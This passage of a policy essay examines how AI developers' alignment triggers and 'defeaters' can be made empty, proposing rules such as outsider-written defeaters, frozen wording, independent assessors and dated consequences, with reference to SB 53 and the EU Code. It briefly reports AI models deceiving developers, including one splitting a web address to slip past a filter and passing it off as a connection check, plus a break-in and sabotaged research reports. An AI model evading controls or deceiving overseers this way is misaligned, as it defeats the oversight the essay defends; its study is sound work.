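7. **Give a range for detection power.** The weakest step sets the upper limit. If reviewers caught nine out of ten planted reports but the developer logs only half of the model's research, the figure for a single act of sabotage is below 50%.
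8. **Record what remains unknown.** Name the kinds of flaw that nobody planted, the records that nobody could see and any signs that the model recognised the tests. Repeat the procedure when the developer changes the model, the monitoring or the wording.

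## What rules would make empty triggers harder to choose?

Nothing requires a developer to let an assessor carry out a procedure like this, or to rewrite a defeater that fails it. Regulators or developers themselves could adopt rules that do. Each rule below blocks one way for a trigger to fail but tends to leave another open, so the rules work better together.

### Outsiders write some of the defeaters

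A developer that writes the whole list of defeaters can leave out the observations it fears most. The list is less likely to be too narrow if critics who think the claim is false write part of it, because they will name things they expect to see. The developer could dispute their defeaters but not delete them. Assurance 2.0 already works this way within an engineering project.

The two sides should write separate lists instead of negotiating a joint one. Bargaining may be why the pandemic bonds had a growth condition, which suited investors better than it suited countries waiting for money.

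The nearest existing example is California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators wrote its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One item is close to an alignment defeater. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

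This wording has some of the same faults as the developers' own. When Claude Mythos 5 split up a web address to get past a filter and passed this off as a connection check, it arguably deceived Anthropic to evade a control, but few people would say this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 probably falls outside the definition too, because the model mostly described its attacks as part of the exercise and didn't hide them. The other items on the list require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. So outsiders can write narrow triggers too, perhaps because they don't want to overwhelm a state office with trivial reports.

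Outsiders often know too little to write good defeaters, which is a common objection to involving them, but they don't have to write the whole list or know the name of every log. A critic could write "the model leaves unfavourable results out of its reports", and a rule could then require the developer's engineers to say which records would show it.

Finding enough qualified, independent critics is harder. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will need to strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors. The report's list of contributors suggests how small the field is. Of the thirteen writers, one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of the five advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but a critic who hopes to work for a developer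 soon may write gentler defeaters.

### The wording stays fixed during an assessment

A developer can also keep a model from tripping a trigger by rewording the trigger during testing. A rule could prevent this by freezing the wording from a stated date until the developer announces the result. The date should be early, preferably before training starts. Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold only weeks before it assessed Mythos 5, so a freeze that began with the final tests might have come too late.

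Current rules don't go this far. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore change a threshold, clear a model under the new wording and explain itself afterwards. Anthropic holds itself to a tighter schedule, publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes together with the chief executive and also makes judgement calls on what the policy means, so the same person can help reword a trigger and then interpret it.

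Freezing a bad test keeps it in use, and Anthropic has a point when it says that its best tests change often. The rule could therefore let a developer tighten a trigger at any time but make it wait for the next model to loosen one. If a change was stricter in one respect and looser in another, as with novel weapons, a model would trip the trigger by meeting either version. The developer would then report results against both wordings for a year or so. This would usually add little work, since assessors can use most of the same evidence for both.

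### Doubt counts against the developer

Ambiguous and unobservable triggers protect a developer because a trigger normally doesn't count as met when there is doubt. A rule could reverse the burden of proof, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for dangerous abilities, so that a trigger counts as met unless the developer can rule it out. Nobody can rule out hidden disloyalty, so a rule for alignment has to apply to particular gaps in the evidence. For example, a defeater could count as met if more than 5% of the month's logs couldn't be opened by reviewers, or if the developer left an assessor's question unanswered for two weeks.

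SB 53 reverses the burden of proof only to protect whistleblowers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This makes sense because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A developer also holds most of the evidence about whether its model has met a threshold, but the law does not shift the burden when California's attorney general brings a case about that.

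### Someone else declares the result

Somebody still has to decide whether the developer has ruled the condition out. If the developer decides, the trigger is as discretionary as before. An outside firm did the calculation for the pandemic bonds, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

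The Long-Term Benefit Trust has some power over this process. Version 3.2 of the policy lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and requires Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers and to brief it regularly. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, although a review that the Trust requests can be private. But neither the Trust nor the reviewers can declare that a model has met a threshold. Anthropic needs the Trust's explicit approval of a Risk Report only if its decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

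Anthropic thinks it would be better for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. It recommends this for the whole industry but hasn't bound itself to follow a third party's decision.

It also matters who chooses and pays the outsider. Anthropic's rules on this are fairly strict. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can't be related to or live with anyone who works there. Anthropic also says they shouldn't be teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI companies. Even so, a reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning assessors from an approved list and collecting their fees from the developers, so that assessors wouldn't lose a client by giving an unwelcome answer.

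Outside assessors will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken declaration could keep a safe and useful model off the market. Developers should be able to appeal, but the trigger should stay tripped during the appeal. Otherwise a developer could appeal every declaration and carry on in the meantime.

### The consequence comes with a date

An independent declaration achieves little if the developer has promised only to "review" the matter. A fixed consequence specifies what the developer will do and by when. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that eight included conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. One of the eight was version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced about two months later with a version that made no general promise to stop.

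A deadline should also start at a moment that the developer can't choose. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from *discovering* a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. In both cases, a developer can delay the deadline by investigating slowly.

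Anthropic had a record of the January break-in but didn't discover it until August. If the break-in had been reportable under SB 53, a report two weeks after the discovery would have been on time. If the deadline had instead been counted from when the transcript was saved, the same report would have been about seven months late, and the company would have had a strong reason to read its transcripts sooner.

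Heavy consequences can make developers reluctant to declare that a trigger has tripped, so it may help to split the consequences into two steps. Within a day or two, the developer would notify the assessor, preserve the logs and stop assigning the model new safety research. These measures are limited enough to take on suspicion alone. The assessor would then have 30 days to investigate, and the developer would have to withdraw the model only if the assessor confirmed the problem or couldn't rule it out in that time.

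### What the current rules require

Four sets of rules are now relevant to the triggers that American frontier developers choose. None of the provisions in this table requires anyone outside the company to check that a trigger is observable.

| Rules | Force | What they ask of a trigger | Who must check that it is observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | A published account of how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds | Nobody |
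| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | Voluntary code that supports the EU's AI Act | "Measurable" tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached | The company that defines the tiers |
| Anthropic's policy | The company's own promise | Reasons for judging whether a model has crossed each threshold | Nobody, though outside reviewers could raise it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing specific | Nobody, unless an auditor chooses to |

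SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must follow the frameworks they publish, and only the attorney general can sue them for failing to. According to a summary on LegiPlex, a bill tracker, an earlier draft included annual audits by independent third parties. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use third parties. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weakened after lobbying by the tech industry, though this doesn't prove that lobbyists got the audits removed. The audits would have covered compliance, which wouldn't have prevented empty triggers, because a developer can comply with a threshold that nobody could ever observe being met.

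By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered. In doing so, it must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify them. The law doesn't require anyone to consider this for the developers' thresholds.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They say one of California's early choices is how detailed published frameworks must be. In making that choice, California could also check whether anyone could observe that a threshold had been met. This may not need a new law, because SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they assess thresholds, and a developer that can't name the records that would show a threshold had been met has arguably not done so. California's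 choice could also matter elsewhere, since AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

The EU's Code comes closest to what is needed because it requires tiers to be "measurable", a standard that a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" would struggle to meet. It also sensibly requires a tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Astra reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework, so there was no higher level that could be used to flag a more dangerous successor. But a company could meet this requirement by setting a tier so high that no model would ever reach it. The Code also requires tiers to be about capabilities, but makes it optional to include a model's propensities, which matter most for alignment.

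Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to consider whether a Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks. A good reviewer might well object on those grounds that nobody could observe a stated condition. The policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". It could establish that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but not whether the conditions in the report were meaningful.

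President Trump and six AI companies agreed to the White House accord in September 2026. It calls for internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, outside evaluation and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

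Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has kept its commitment to hire an auditor. But these commitments concern activity rather than results, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors could still do a lot of good if their contracts required them to test whether the companies' own triggers can be set off. The companies will be negotiating those contracts in the same weeks.

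### Enforceable promises tend to become vague

SB 53 lets a state enforce promises that companies once made voluntarily. Unfortunately, this makes a clear promise riskier for the company than a vague one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have a 20% chance of breaking a commitment. One has worded it so exactly that the attorney general could prove 80% of breaches, and the other so loosely that the figure is 10%. At the maximum fine, the exact promise has an expected cost of

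$$0.2\times0.8\times\$1{,}000{,}000=\$160{,}000,$$

and the vague one costs $20,000. A developer that promised nothing would pay nothing.

These sums are trivial for companies with revenue above $500 million, but an enforcement action could bring bad publicity and private lawsuits, so lawyers have good reason to prefer loose wording. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI answered that its own framework was ambiguous. Anthropic now describes the aims in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it deals with legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents. A company's most ambitious text may therefore not be its most enforceable, though there can be innocent reasons for separating them, such as a statute defining a term differently.

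This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic gave other reasons for weakening its promises, and companies wrote vague thresholds long before anyone could fine them. Still, the incentive is real, and larger fines for broken promises would strengthen it.

A regulator could instead penalise vague wording. SB 53 already lets the attorney general seek a fine if a developer fails to publish a compliant document. If a compliant framework had to list the records, people and dates behind each threshold, a developer would gain nothing by leaving them out. Regulators could also read an ambiguous commitment against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to provide the misalignment safeguards that it said it never meant to promise.

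Companies would probably respond with wording that was exact but narrow, so outsiders also need to write some of the defeaters. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may help a little. A developer that announces "no threshold has been met" when it kept no relevant records is arguably misleading people. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and an executive may not know how little the company has recorded.

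### Keeping some of the test secret

A developer, or a model that has read the published text, can learn to avoid exactly what a public defeater describes. But if the defeater stays secret, the public can't tell whether it is any good or whether the developer has changed it.

One compromise is to publish the condition and keep the details of the test private. Everyone would know that the claim fails if the model doctors research reports, but only the assessor would know which reports reviewers will check and what the planted ones look like. To make later changes to these details detectable, the assessor could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that describes them. Anyone who later received the text could recompute the code, and even a one-word change would give a different result.

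The hash proves only that nobody altered the text, so a developer could still hash an empty test. Someone outside the company has to read the private part in advance and be free to say publicly that it is inadequate. SB 53 is a modest precedent. It lets developers redact published documents if they keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits.

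### If the company would go ahead anyway

Even if all these rules work, a developer might still release a model without a convincing argument that it is safe. For very powerful models, such an argument may be out of reach for years, because it would have to cover both theft by the most capable states and the possibility that the model is scheming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society would accept a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, and that excellent test results still leave a 4% chance that the model is scheming and would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The developer's controls would then have to stop seven out of eight such models. The developer would also have to prove that they do, even though the models may be better than its own staff at finding gaps in the controls.

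A company in that position would face a very long pause. Its leaders might decide to carry on, for the reasons Anthropic gave in version 3.0 of its policy, and they could be right. If they do, a defeater that requires them to stop is an empty threat, because they will either avoid declaring it met or declare it met and continue.

This is a good argument against relying on triggers alone, and against using scarce expertise on tests whose bad results nobody would act on. But companies would go ahead partly because their competitors would, and a law that applies to all of them weakens that reason. Some companies may welcome such a law. In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

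A tripped defeater can also help people besides the developer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June presidential order that told officials to design a framework for giving the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy calls the framework secretive, so outsiders may never learn what the officials find. If a developer's own defeater had tripped, the officials would know where to look first, even if the company had already decided to go ahead.

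Defeaters can also carry consequences that a company would accept under competitive pressure. A company might refuse to withdraw its best model but agree to stop using it for safety research, add human reviewers or tell customers that the safety claim no longer holds. It is more likely to keep these smaller promises than a promise to pause.
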